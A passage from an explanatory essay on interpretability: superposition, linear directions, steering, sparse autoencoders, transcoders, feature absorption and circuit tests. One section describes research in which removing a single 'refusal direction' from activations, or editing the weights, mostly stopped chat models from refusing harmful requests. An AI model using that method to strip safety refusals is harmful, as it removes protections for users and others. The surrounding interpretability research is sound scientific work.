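Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. For each feature in the triangle this gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the three together use up the two available dimensions. For two features that point in opposite directions along one line, it gives 1/2 each.

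Interference is a good test for theories of function. Whenever feature 1 is active, it lowers the readout for feature 2 by 1/2. This effect is regular, but producing it is not the function of W₁, just as making a sound is not the function of the heart. ReLU usually discards the effect, but such by-products are harder to set aside in a large network. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss connections between features that exist only because the features share dimensions. They see these connections as a central obstacle to moving from explaining one output to explaining how the model works in general.

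### How far the toy model carries over

The hidden layer above has no nonlinearity, so its axes are not privileged, which makes it more like a residual stream than an MLP. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with ReLU on the hidden layer. When features were common, many neurons represented one feature each, and as features became sparser, neurons represented several. Some networks contained both kinds of neuron. They also trained a network to compute the absolute value of each feature with too few hidden neurons, and it could still do useful computation, so networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them.

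None of this proves that large models do the same. The synthetic features are independent of one another, and Elhage and colleagues expect the neat geometry to be partly a product of the setup. When features tended to occur together, their networks tended to place them at right angles, which avoids interference where it would matter most. More recent theory also suggests that the outcome varies. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes one regime in which the vectors overlap but the network still fails to represent some features, and another in which it represents them all. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the learned vectors sometimes resemble an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount, as in the triangle. If features differ in frequency, only the more common ones tend to form this arrangement.

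Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons could have the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Both neurons would respond to both features, yet there are only as many features as dimensions, the features don't interfere, and a 45° rotation would give each its own neuron. A neuron can also come to respond to several related things through what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, which doesn't depend on a shortage of dimensions.

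In the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues also predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and use only a few of the blocks for each token. Superposition lets a model use fewer neurons, which is much less of an advantage if inactive neurons require no computation. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model with only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters active at a time. Their finding that most of its neurons have one main mode could therefore be true without carrying over to models that run every neuron on every token.

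### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work on directions rests on the hypothesis that networks represent features linearly. If the features f₁, f₂, … have strengths x₁, x₂, …, then the activation vector is approximately x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each Wᵢ is a fixed direction for the feature fᵢ. The features can be very complicated functions of the input, because only the step from features to activations has to be linear. For example, in word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is near the vector for "queen".

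*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes at least three claims that people had been calling the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that differences such as "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" point in the same direction. The second is that a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of activations, can read off a concept's value. The third is that adding a vector to the activations changes the concept in the model's output without changing unrelated ones. The toy model uses Wᵢ for both reading and changing a concept, but in general the best direction for reading a concept need not be the best one for changing it.

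Park and colleagues also showed that a language model's outputs don't determine the angles between its directions. The model scores each possible next word by the dot product λ · γ of a context vector λ and a word vector γ. If we replace every λ with Aλ and every γ with A⁻ᵀγ, for any invertible matrix A, all the scores stay the same, but the angles can change. Park and colleagues proposed a different inner product, chosen so that concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. With this inner product, the direction for reading a concept corresponds to the direction for changing it.

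The hypothesis passed a fairly risky test in a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. A nonlinear probe could recover which squares held black or white pieces. When researchers changed the activations so that the probe indicated a different board, the model output moves that were legal on that board. But linear probes failed, so the model looked like it was using a feature that it didn't represent linearly. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Neel Nanda recounts that Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, suggested that the model might be using different features linearly.

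Nanda then found them. The model represents a piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and a linear probe can recover this. Let c be +1 for the mover's piece and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A piece is black exactly when ct = +1, and no weighted sum of c and t gives that product, for the same reason that the animal's readout could not solve the lever task. Nanda also edited the board by moving the activations along the probe's directions, and the model went on to play legal moves in the edited position. The result supports linearity, but it also shows that a failed probe may only mean that the researcher probed for the wrong feature. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can always propose another feature.

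### Finding a direction and intervening on it

The simplest way to find a direction for a property is to average the activations over inputs that have the property and subtract the average over inputs that lack it. The result is called a difference of means. A researcher can test the direction by removing it from the activations, as in the ablation of (1, 1)/√2 above, or by adding a multiple of it, which is called steering.

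The direction found for a concept depends on what the concept is compared with. In the first toy network, the activations are (2, 1) for the dog picture, (1, 1) for the rug and (0, 0) for the car. Subtracting the rug's activations from the dog's gives the direction (1, 0), and adding it to the rug's activations raises the score from 4 to the dog's 7. Subtracting the car's activations instead gives (2, 1), which includes fur as well as a snout. Adding that to the car's activations also gives a score of 7, but adding it to the rug's gives (3, 2) and a score of 11, higher than any real dog's. Either vector could be called the "dog direction", so readers given only that name can't know what dogs were compared with.

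The best-known result of this kind in a language model comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful and harmless requests, and computed the difference between the mean residual stream activations for the two sets at each layer and at several token positions after the request. This gave many candidate directions for each model, and they kept the one that worked best on a separate set of requests.

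Removing this direction at every layer and token mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it during harmless requests made the models refuse those. Changing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that none could write along the direction, made the removal permanent. The edited models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

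Because removing and adding the direction had opposite effects, and other abilities mostly survived, this is much better evidence than a probe would provide. But it doesn't settle what the direction is for. It could represent that a request is harmful, or it could be a later signal that triggers the refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction made a model treat harmless requests as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction produced refusals without changing the model's judgement of the request. The refusal direction is therefore better described as triggering refusal than as detecting harm.

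The word "single" in the 2024 title has not held up as well. Also in 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They found several, and also cones of directions in which any positively weighted mixture of a few basis directions controls refusal. They also showed that two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because removing one changes how much of the other appears in later layers. These results are compatible with the causal claim about Arditi and colleagues' direction, but not with the further inference, which Joshi and colleagues warned about, that this direction is *the* refusal mechanism.

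### Learning the direction from the intervention

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a hypothesis about a variable in the computation and looks for the directions that carry it. The researcher runs the network on a base input and on a source input. DAS rotates the activation space, replaces a few of the rotated coordinates in the base run with their values from the source run, and rotates back. It then adjusts the rotation until the network's output is what the hypothesis predicts for a base input with the source's value of that variable. For a single direction v of length 1, the new activations are

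h_new = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · v) v

Suppose the hypothetical variable is whether the picture has a snout, the base is the rug and the source is the dog. The correct output after the swap is 7, since a rug with a snout has the same inputs as the dog. Swapping along the direction (1, 0) gives (2, 1) and a score of 7. Swapping along (3, 1)/√10 gives (1.9, 1.3), which also scores 3 × 1.9 + 1.3 = 7. The activations of dogs and rugs differ along the first direction, while the second points along the weights that the output uses to read the layer. One pair of pictures isn't enough for DAS to distinguish the two directions, because both give the correct output.

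Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised a more serious problem in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* A swap can succeed along a direction that the network doesn't use. Suppose we call the toy network's unused third unit, which copies the snout input, A, and add a unit B that has an output weight of 6 but is zero for every picture. Patching either unit from the dog to the rug doesn't change the score, because A doesn't affect the output and B has the same value in both runs. Suppose we instead swap along the direction (1, 1)/√2 in the plane of these two units. The rug has (0, 0) and the dog has (1, 0), so the patched rug gets (1/2, 1/2), and B raises the score by 3, exactly as a genuine swap of the snout variable would.

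The swap has taken information from a unit that the network never uses and switched on a unit with it that the network never activates by itself. On Cummins's analysis, the direction has no snout-detecting function, because nothing the network does by itself depends on it. An explanation of how the network recognizes dogs would not mention it. Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on a task of completing sentences with the right name, and in recall of facts. They also showed a case in which swapping a subspace did find a direction that the model uses.

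In a reply published in early 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is so broad that it includes explanations everyone would accept, because good directions normally have some component that later weights ignore. They also attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had found in practice to the way that group had trained and evaluated DAS. The reply is persuasive about the definition, because an ignored component isn't a fault in itself. In the dog and rug example, output weights of (3, 1) ignore part of (1, 0), which is still a good direction. But the example with units A and B would still mislead anyone who checked only whether the swap worked. The problem is easier to detect from the activations after the swap, because B takes the value 1/2, which no picture produces.

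### Circles, curves and products

A direction carries one number, and some features seem to need more. Engels and colleagues argued this in 2024, in a paper first titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They found that language models represent the days of the week as points arranged in a circle, and the months as well. Identifying a day takes two coordinates. On a unit circle with Monday at 0° and the days equally spaced, Tuesday is at about 51° and Sunday at about −51°, so both have the value 0.62 along the axis through Monday. The circle suits calendar arithmetic because "two days later" is the same rotation from any starting day. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered calendar arithmetic questions, and found that the models use it.

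It is better to assign the function to the plane that contains the circle than to treat the horizontal and vertical coordinates as two separate features. Neither coordinate has a function that can be described without the other, just as knowing how far east a compass needle's tip lies isn't enough to tell which way it points. Engels and colleagues made this precise by asking whether a feature of several dimensions splits into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together, and the circle does neither. A defender of linear representations can still count the circle as two features, and Elhage and colleagues had already acknowledged that whether a representation is linear depends on what we count as a feature.

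Some features lie on more complicated curves. In 2025 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line, and the points for successive counts form a curve that winds through a space of about six dimensions. Attention heads rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the line width to estimate how much room is left. Sparse autoencoders, the subject of the next section, break the curve into features that each cover a range of counts. Those features are real directions, but a list of them leaves out their order along the curve, which the attention heads rely on.

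McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. If a model represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same representation, because addition ignores order. To tell them apart, the model has to record which word fills which role.

They propose that networks do this by multiplication, using Smolensky's tensor product representation. Each word, or filler, has a vector f, and each role has a vector r. The matrix f ⊗ r represents a word in its role, and its entries are the products of every number in f with every number in r. The network adds up the matrices for all the pairs. Suppose cats is (1, 0), dogs is (0, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). If we ignore the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while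 "dogs chase cats" gives the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). A linear map then turns the matrix into an ordinary activation vector, so a person looking at its numbers would not see the roles.

McCoy and colleagues tested this on several networks, most thoroughly on the language model GPT-OSS-20b doing arithmetic, syllogisms, simple Python and three kinds of sentence transformation. They trained a formula of this type to imitate the model's own vectors, then replaced the originals with the imitations across all layers. The model's accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task. They also edited single pairs by subtracting one pair's vector and adding another's. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Over 31 types of edit, including one that moved the word "polite" from the tourists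 to the economists, the average success rate was 90.3%.

A sum of directions could also keep the two sentences apart if "cats as subject" and "cats as object" each had its own direction. McCoy and colleagues think this unlikely because 10,000 words and 20 roles would require 200,000 directions, whereas the multiplicative scheme needs only 10,020 vectors. Their better argument comes from an experiment in which they trained the multiplicative formula while withholding certain pairs, such as C in third position, and then tested it on sequences that contained those pairs. If each pair had an unrelated direction, the formula could only match the withheld letters to their positions by chance, and with three letters it would be right one time in six. It scored well above that for nearly all the networks. The main exceptions were arithmetic in GPT-OSS and one of the small transformers.

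These experiments still leave room for atomic directions. The researchers chose the roles by hand, for tasks where the roles are fairly obvious, and they say that networks may use atomic concepts as well as pairs. The results also don't require us to give up directions altogether, since each pair still has one and the edits add and subtract vectors. But they change which functions we assign to directions. The direction for "cats as subject" would be a product of two reusable parts, and "marks the subject" would be a function of the role vector, which contributes to many directions but is not a direction itself.

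The edits also show that the model represents a word's role at more than one position in the text. When McCoy and colleagues changed only the vectors at the edited word's own position, replacing one word with another worked almost as well as before. Moving a word to a new role worked much less often, because the vectors for other words in the sentence still encoded the old role.

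## Dictionary features

Probes, differences of means and distributed alignment search start from a property the researcher has chosen, such as refusal or having a snout, so they don't show what else a layer represents. Dictionary methods start from the activations instead, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction in the dictionary is for. Many researchers came to think that these dictionary features, rather than neurons, are the parts of a network that have functions.

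A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can write the same activation vector in many ways, so it has to rebuild each vector from only a few directions. In the triangle of three directions in two dimensions, the activation vector (1, 0) equals W₁, but it also equals 2W₁ + W₂ + W₃, 3W₁ + 2W₂ + 2W₃, and infinitely many other combinations. W₁ alone is the sparsest of these, and if features are rare, it is also the most likely to be right.

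### Sparse autoencoders step by step

An SAE is a network with one hidden layer. Researchers train it on the activations of the model they want to study and leave that model unchanged. Given an activation vector x, the first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes one number for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's list of encoder weights and bᵢ is a constant. With a negative bᵢ, the ReLU keeps the feature at zero unless x matches eᵢ closely enough. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions dᵢ of the active features, plus a constant vector b:

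x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all these values to minimize the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ, that discourages the use of many features at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this loss in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They included the length ‖dᵢ‖ so that training couldn't reduce the penalty by making the activations small and the directions long.

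The penalty also biases training towards activations that are slightly too low. Suppose x = (1, 0), one feature has the direction (1, 0), and λ is 0.1. An activation of 1 reconstructs x exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1. An activation of 0.95 gives an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095, so the loss is lower, at 0.0975. This bias is called shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues thought it did significant harm. Many newer dictionaries drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each vector.

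A dictionary feature consists of a direction dᵢ in the model's activation space and an encoder, which belongs to the SAE. So in the claim "feature i detects Arabic", the detector is, strictly speaking, outside the network. This is one reason to want a simple encoder. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) raises the concern that stronger algorithms might recover features that the model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder works much like an MLP layer, so if one weighted sum and a ReLU are enough to detect a feature, a neuron in a later layer could detect it too.

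### Transcoders

An SAE is trained to reproduce its input vector. A transcoder has the same encoder, nonlinearity, decoder and pressure towards sparsity, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. In the toy dog network, an SAE on the hidden layer would receive (2, 1) for the dog picture, and its target output would also be (2, 1). A transcoder would receive the inputs (1, 1, 0), for fur, snout and wheels, and its target output would be the score of 7.

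*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) favors transcoders over SAEs because their features are easier to trace back to the inputs that produced them. An SAE feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes this tracing hard. A transcoder feature reads the layer's input through a single set of weights. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness to the model and human interpretability.

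A transcoder is a substitute for a layer, and it can produce nearly the same outputs by different steps. Studying the transcoder may therefore not show how the layer works, just as studying a printed multiplication table does not show how a person multiplies.

### The monosemanticity experiments

Bricken and colleagues first tried to train language models whose neurons would be easy to interpret from the start, by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time. This didn't work, and they explained why with a model that has a single on-off neuron. Suppose four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each makes a different next token certain. If the neuron fires only for A, the model has to guess among three tokens whenever A is absent, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the model always has to guess between two tokens,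 and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition.

*Towards Monosemanticity* studied a trained one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using sparse autoencoders trained on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The dictionary it examined most closely had 4,096 features, eight for each neuron. One of the researchers scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. He saw examples from the whole range of each unit's activation, because polysemantic neurons often seem to have a single meaning when only their strongest examples are shown. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. Relying on a single rater from the team isn't ideal, but features also did better in an automated test. Anthropic's model Claude wrote descriptions of the units and then used them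 to judge which output tokens each unit would promote. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and to images of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

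Researchers tested the features by steering, which here meant holding one feature's activation at a chosen value. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to many kinds of error in computer code, such as misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not to typos in English prose. When the researchers increased its activation on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

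The researchers had chosen these labels by looking at what activates the features, and they steered on inputs where the features were otherwise inactive, so the labels could have failed to predict the effects of steering. But in normal operation, a feature's activation is never negative or ten times its maximum. As with the illusory directions that Makelov, Lange and Nanda described, an intervention can work by putting the network in a state that it never normally reaches. Steering therefore shows what effect a direction can have on the output, but not necessarily what effect it normally has.

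### Dictionaries since 2025

Features can be spread over several layers, which Templeton and colleagues regarded as a fundamental problem for dictionaries that cover one layer at a time. In 2025, researchers looking for circuits began to use cross-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes these as reading the input of one MLP and learning to predict contributions to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. Each feature has one reading direction and several writing directions, so its function no longer belongs to a direction in a single layer.

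In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many features were copies of single neurons. Each copy reads and writes in almost the same directions as its neuron. In late layers of the Gemma models, these copies made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on the size of the model, but 58% to 83% of the feature activity. Early layers had hardly any copies.

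Templeton and colleagues had found something different in Sonnet, where 82% of the features they checked had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. The two results come from different models and different kinds of dictionary, and the Sonnet dictionary was trained on the residual stream, to which every earlier layer contributes. Still, the late-layer result means that in some places it makes no difference whether functions are assigned to features or to neurons.

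Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked whether transcoders compute the same way as the layers they replace. They compared the Jacobian of each transcoder with that of its layer. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The Jacobians agreed mainly where the features copied neurons. The other features varied more from one training run to the next, though they included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski could also train transcoders in which each of these features combined a few neurons, with little loss in reconstruction accuracy.

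### The case for features

Evidence that a feature has a function can come from a match between what triggers it and what effect it has. Bricken and colleagues documented the best example, a feature that responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% when its activation is high. Subtracting the feature from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding it at its maximum made the model generate Arabic script.

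No single neuron would have worked as well as the feature. The neuron whose activity was most similar to the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and at least 27 neurons contributed noticeably to the feature's direction.

The match between trigger and effect is more impressive because the SAE was trained on the activations alone, without the later layers of the model, which determine the effect. It could therefore have found patterns in the text that the model never uses.

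On Cummins's theory, a feature must also help explain some capacity, and the evidence that it does can depend on the capacity. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Features for Kobe Bryant, California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". When the sentence was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, removing the California feature had little effect. On the first prompt, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that mattered most, so activity alone is a poor guide to a feature's role.

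### Splitting

The number of features for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary. In the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, with 512 features, one feature responded to base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One responded mainly to letters in base64 text, and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers found that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature for San Francisco split in the same way:

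| Features in dictionary | San Francisco features | Features that were never active in a large sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | about 2% |
| 4 million | 2 | about 35% |
| 34 million | 11 | about 65% |

Feature splitting need not undermine claims about function. The heart's function is to pump blood, and each of its chambers has a function too. Similarly, "detects base64" and "detects digits in base64" can both be correct in explanations at different levels of detail. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a small dictionary usefully summarizes what a larger one would contain.

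It is harder to say where splitting should stop. A dictionary with enough elements could have one for each training example, and it would explain nothing. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three colour features and three shape features. A large dictionary could reach a lower training loss by learning nine features, one for each combination, because each object would activate one feature instead of two. The description "detects red triangles" would fit the activations of one of these nine features, but the model would have no separate part for red triangles.

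### Absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found the worse problem that a feature can stay inactive on inputs that contain its direction. If a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" with perpendicular unit vectors s and t, its activations on "short" contain s + t. An SAE with one feature for each direction would activate both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But if the second feature has the direction (s + t)/√2, it can reconstruct s + t alone with an activation of √2, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. The first feature then has to stay at zero on "short", even though the word starts with S, because activating it would add too much s to the reconstruction.

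Chanin and colleagues tested an SAE on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE merged their two directions, and the broader feature stopped responding when both were present.

They then looked at SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One feature appeared to detect words that start with S and classified them fairly well, but it didn't respond to "short". A different feature, which responded to "short" in its various spellings, was active on that word instead. This feature pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active as the first feature usually was, so it contributed about as much to that direction. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter much more than ablating any other feature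 did. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, hundreds in all, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary didn't solve the problem.

So "this feature detects words that start with S" is false, and a list of the words that activate the feature most doesn't show the exceptions. The "short" feature also represents the fact that the word starts with S, which its label leaves out. The S feature misses "short" because of the SAE's penalty, not because the model lacks the information, since a linear probe on the same activations could tell that "short" starts with S. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't representing something. Chanin and colleagues point out that this matters for anyone who hopes to use a single feature to monitor a model for deception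 or bias.

### What the dictionary leaves out

No dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly. One way to measure the shortfall is to put the reconstruction back into the model and see how much worse it predicts:

share recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's output replaces the layer's activations, and L_zero is its loss when those activations are set to zero. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss, and their largest, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%. They warned against reading too much into these figures, since each further gain may require many more features than the last.

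For Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The rest could be noise that the model ignores or something it relies on, and the variance explained isn't enough to determine which. Some of what is missing is certainly knowledge. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues estimated that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion active features. A model could still represent a rare concept by combining common ones, such as "large city", "in New York state" and "not the capital".

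Researchers who want to ablate a feature without disturbing anything else usually add the reconstruction error back in, as Chanin and colleagues did. This tests the feature in isolation, but the model still uses whatever the dictionary doesn't capture. A successful ablation is therefore evidence about the feature, not about how complete the dictionary is.

### When the label is wrong

Dictionaries are too large for people to label, so a language model usually writes the descriptions, as GPT-4 did for neurons. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) checked some of these labels for Llama 3.1 8B, using published SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. Its first example, a layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Increasing the feature's activation changed the model's continuation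 of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" actually responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model used "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature supposedly for Morocco responded to "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals".

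The labels also failed to distinguish between features on similar topics. Five features in layer 18 had labels about coffee, and the researchers chose ten terms to fit each label. The feature with the matching label was the strongest responder for only two of the five sets of terms. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" didn't respond to the word "coffee" alone, but it did respond after "cup of", including in "cup of poison". Steering was erratic too. A moderate increase in a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase changed it to tennis.

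Ronge and colleagues selected these cases as warnings, so the cases can't show how common such failures are. The "coff" feature has a consistent trigger and a matching effect, so it would be a good bearer of a function if it had a better label. The drinks feature is more troubling because it's unclear what label would fit. A feature labeled as being about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens, so it can hardly have the function of detecting climate change.

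### Whether a network consists of features

These problems could all have technical solutions, but *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, raises a doubt that better dictionaries wouldn't remove. It distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions, from a strong version, on which they represent all or nearly all of them that way. Finding more directions supports the weak version, which the writer accepts, but gives little support to the strong one. The essay also questions the assumption that people can understand each direction's meaning in isolation. A direction might instead work like the counter in a program that repeats a step ten times. The counter has a clear role, but nobody could discover it by looking at which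 inputs activate it.

The essay's main argument against the strong version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A chess program that always moves its knights legally might contain a part that represents the rule, which other parts use. Or it might have only many small dispositions that together produce legal moves, with no part that represents the rule. Some dispositions must be of this second kind, because a part that represents a rule still needs something to apply it. If so, circuits may come first, and features may be by-products of some circuits.

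Cummins's theory is compatible with this, because it doesn't require any of the parts to represent the rule. But a plan to understand a network by listing all its features, or to make it safe by checking the list for dangerous ones, would fail.

Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features, but they found that a second transformer, trained from a different random start, had similar features, with a median correlation of 0.72 between the closest matches. That makes it less likely that the features are merely a product of the method. A commenter on the essay pointed out that researchers can't tell with present techniques whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true but involves features people can't interpret. The writer agreed that this was hard to test, but added that large enough dictionaries should converge on a true set of features if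 one existed, and that they hadn't done so even in toy models. A claim about one feature, such as the Arabic one, requires only the weak hypothesis.

### What is represented and what is computed

Even a complete list of features might leave out how a network gets from one feature to the next. The clearest example is a small transformer trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Given two numbers a and b, it has to output their sum, starting again from zero at some number p. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* reported that the network represents a and b through sines and cosines, such as cos(ωa), where ω is a multiple of 2π/p. Its MLP appeared to multiply these together, which gives what the answer requires, because

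cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb)

A list of features could contain everything in this equation. But a ReLU neuron can only clip a weighted sum, so the list leaves open how the layer multiplies. *Modular Addition Without Black-boxes* later found that the MLP approximates an integral. In idealized form, each neuron has its own phase φ, computes ReLU(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ)), and adds to the score of each possible answer c in proportion to cos(ωc + 2φ). If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over all the neurons is approximately proportional to

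∫ ReLU(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ)) cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = (4/3) |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| cos(ω(a + b − c))

with φ running from 0 to 2π. The last factor is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one slice of the integral, just as thin rectangles add up to the area under a curve. This is a causal-role function of the neuron, though it isn't the detection of anything, and a search for the concept that excites each neuron would miss it.

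Transcoders partly answer the objection because they learn to map a layer's inputs to its outputs. But a transcoder could solve modular addition with a lookup table, using a separate feature for each pair of numbers, even though the layer itself integrates. The disagreement between Jacobians in Shabalin and Piotrowski's study suggests that transcoders for large models also compute outputs differently from the layers they imitate.

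Dictionary features can be useful for testing even if they don't copy the network's steps. If a model behaves the same way on all the inputs that activate a feature, a researcher can check one case per feature instead of every input. But the lookup table matches the integral only on the pairs it covers, so a researcher who has only the table can't predict what the network will do with other pairs.

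## Circuits and groups of neurons

Each neuron in the modular addition network computes one slice of an integral, so any description of its job has to mention the neurons that compute the other slices. Cases like this support the view that functions belong primarily to organised groups. On this view, a neuron or attention head has a function only through its place in a group, as a goalkeeper has a job only in a team. According to *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025), neuroscientists think of circuits, meaning connected neurons along which signals flow, as the units whose functions explain cognition and behaviour.

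Cummins's theory allows this, because the containing system in a function claim needn't be the whole network. A researcher can explain a network's ability to do a task by what a circuit does, and then explain the circuit's ability by what its members do. But the theory doesn't require a group between a part and the network. Unit 1 of the toy network contributes directly to the dog score, so a claim about its function needn't mention a circuit. The group view is more convincing for a part whose job can't be described without the other members of its group.

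### Testing a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat a network as a graph M, whose nodes are parts of the computation, such as attention heads or neurons, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit C is a subgraph of M. Other researchers use features from SAEs or transcoders as the nodes. To see what a circuit can do by itself, Wang and colleagues "knock out" every node outside C by replacing its activity with an average. F(C) is the average task score in this condition, and F(M) is the score of the intact network.

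A circuit is *faithful* if it does the task about as well as the whole network, so that

|F(M) − F(C)| is small.

It is *complete* if the two still behave alike after the same damage. For every set K of nodes in C,

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small,

where C \ K is the circuit without the nodes in K. Wang and colleagues also want a circuit to be *minimal*, with no idle nodes. For each node v in C, there should be some set K of other nodes in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

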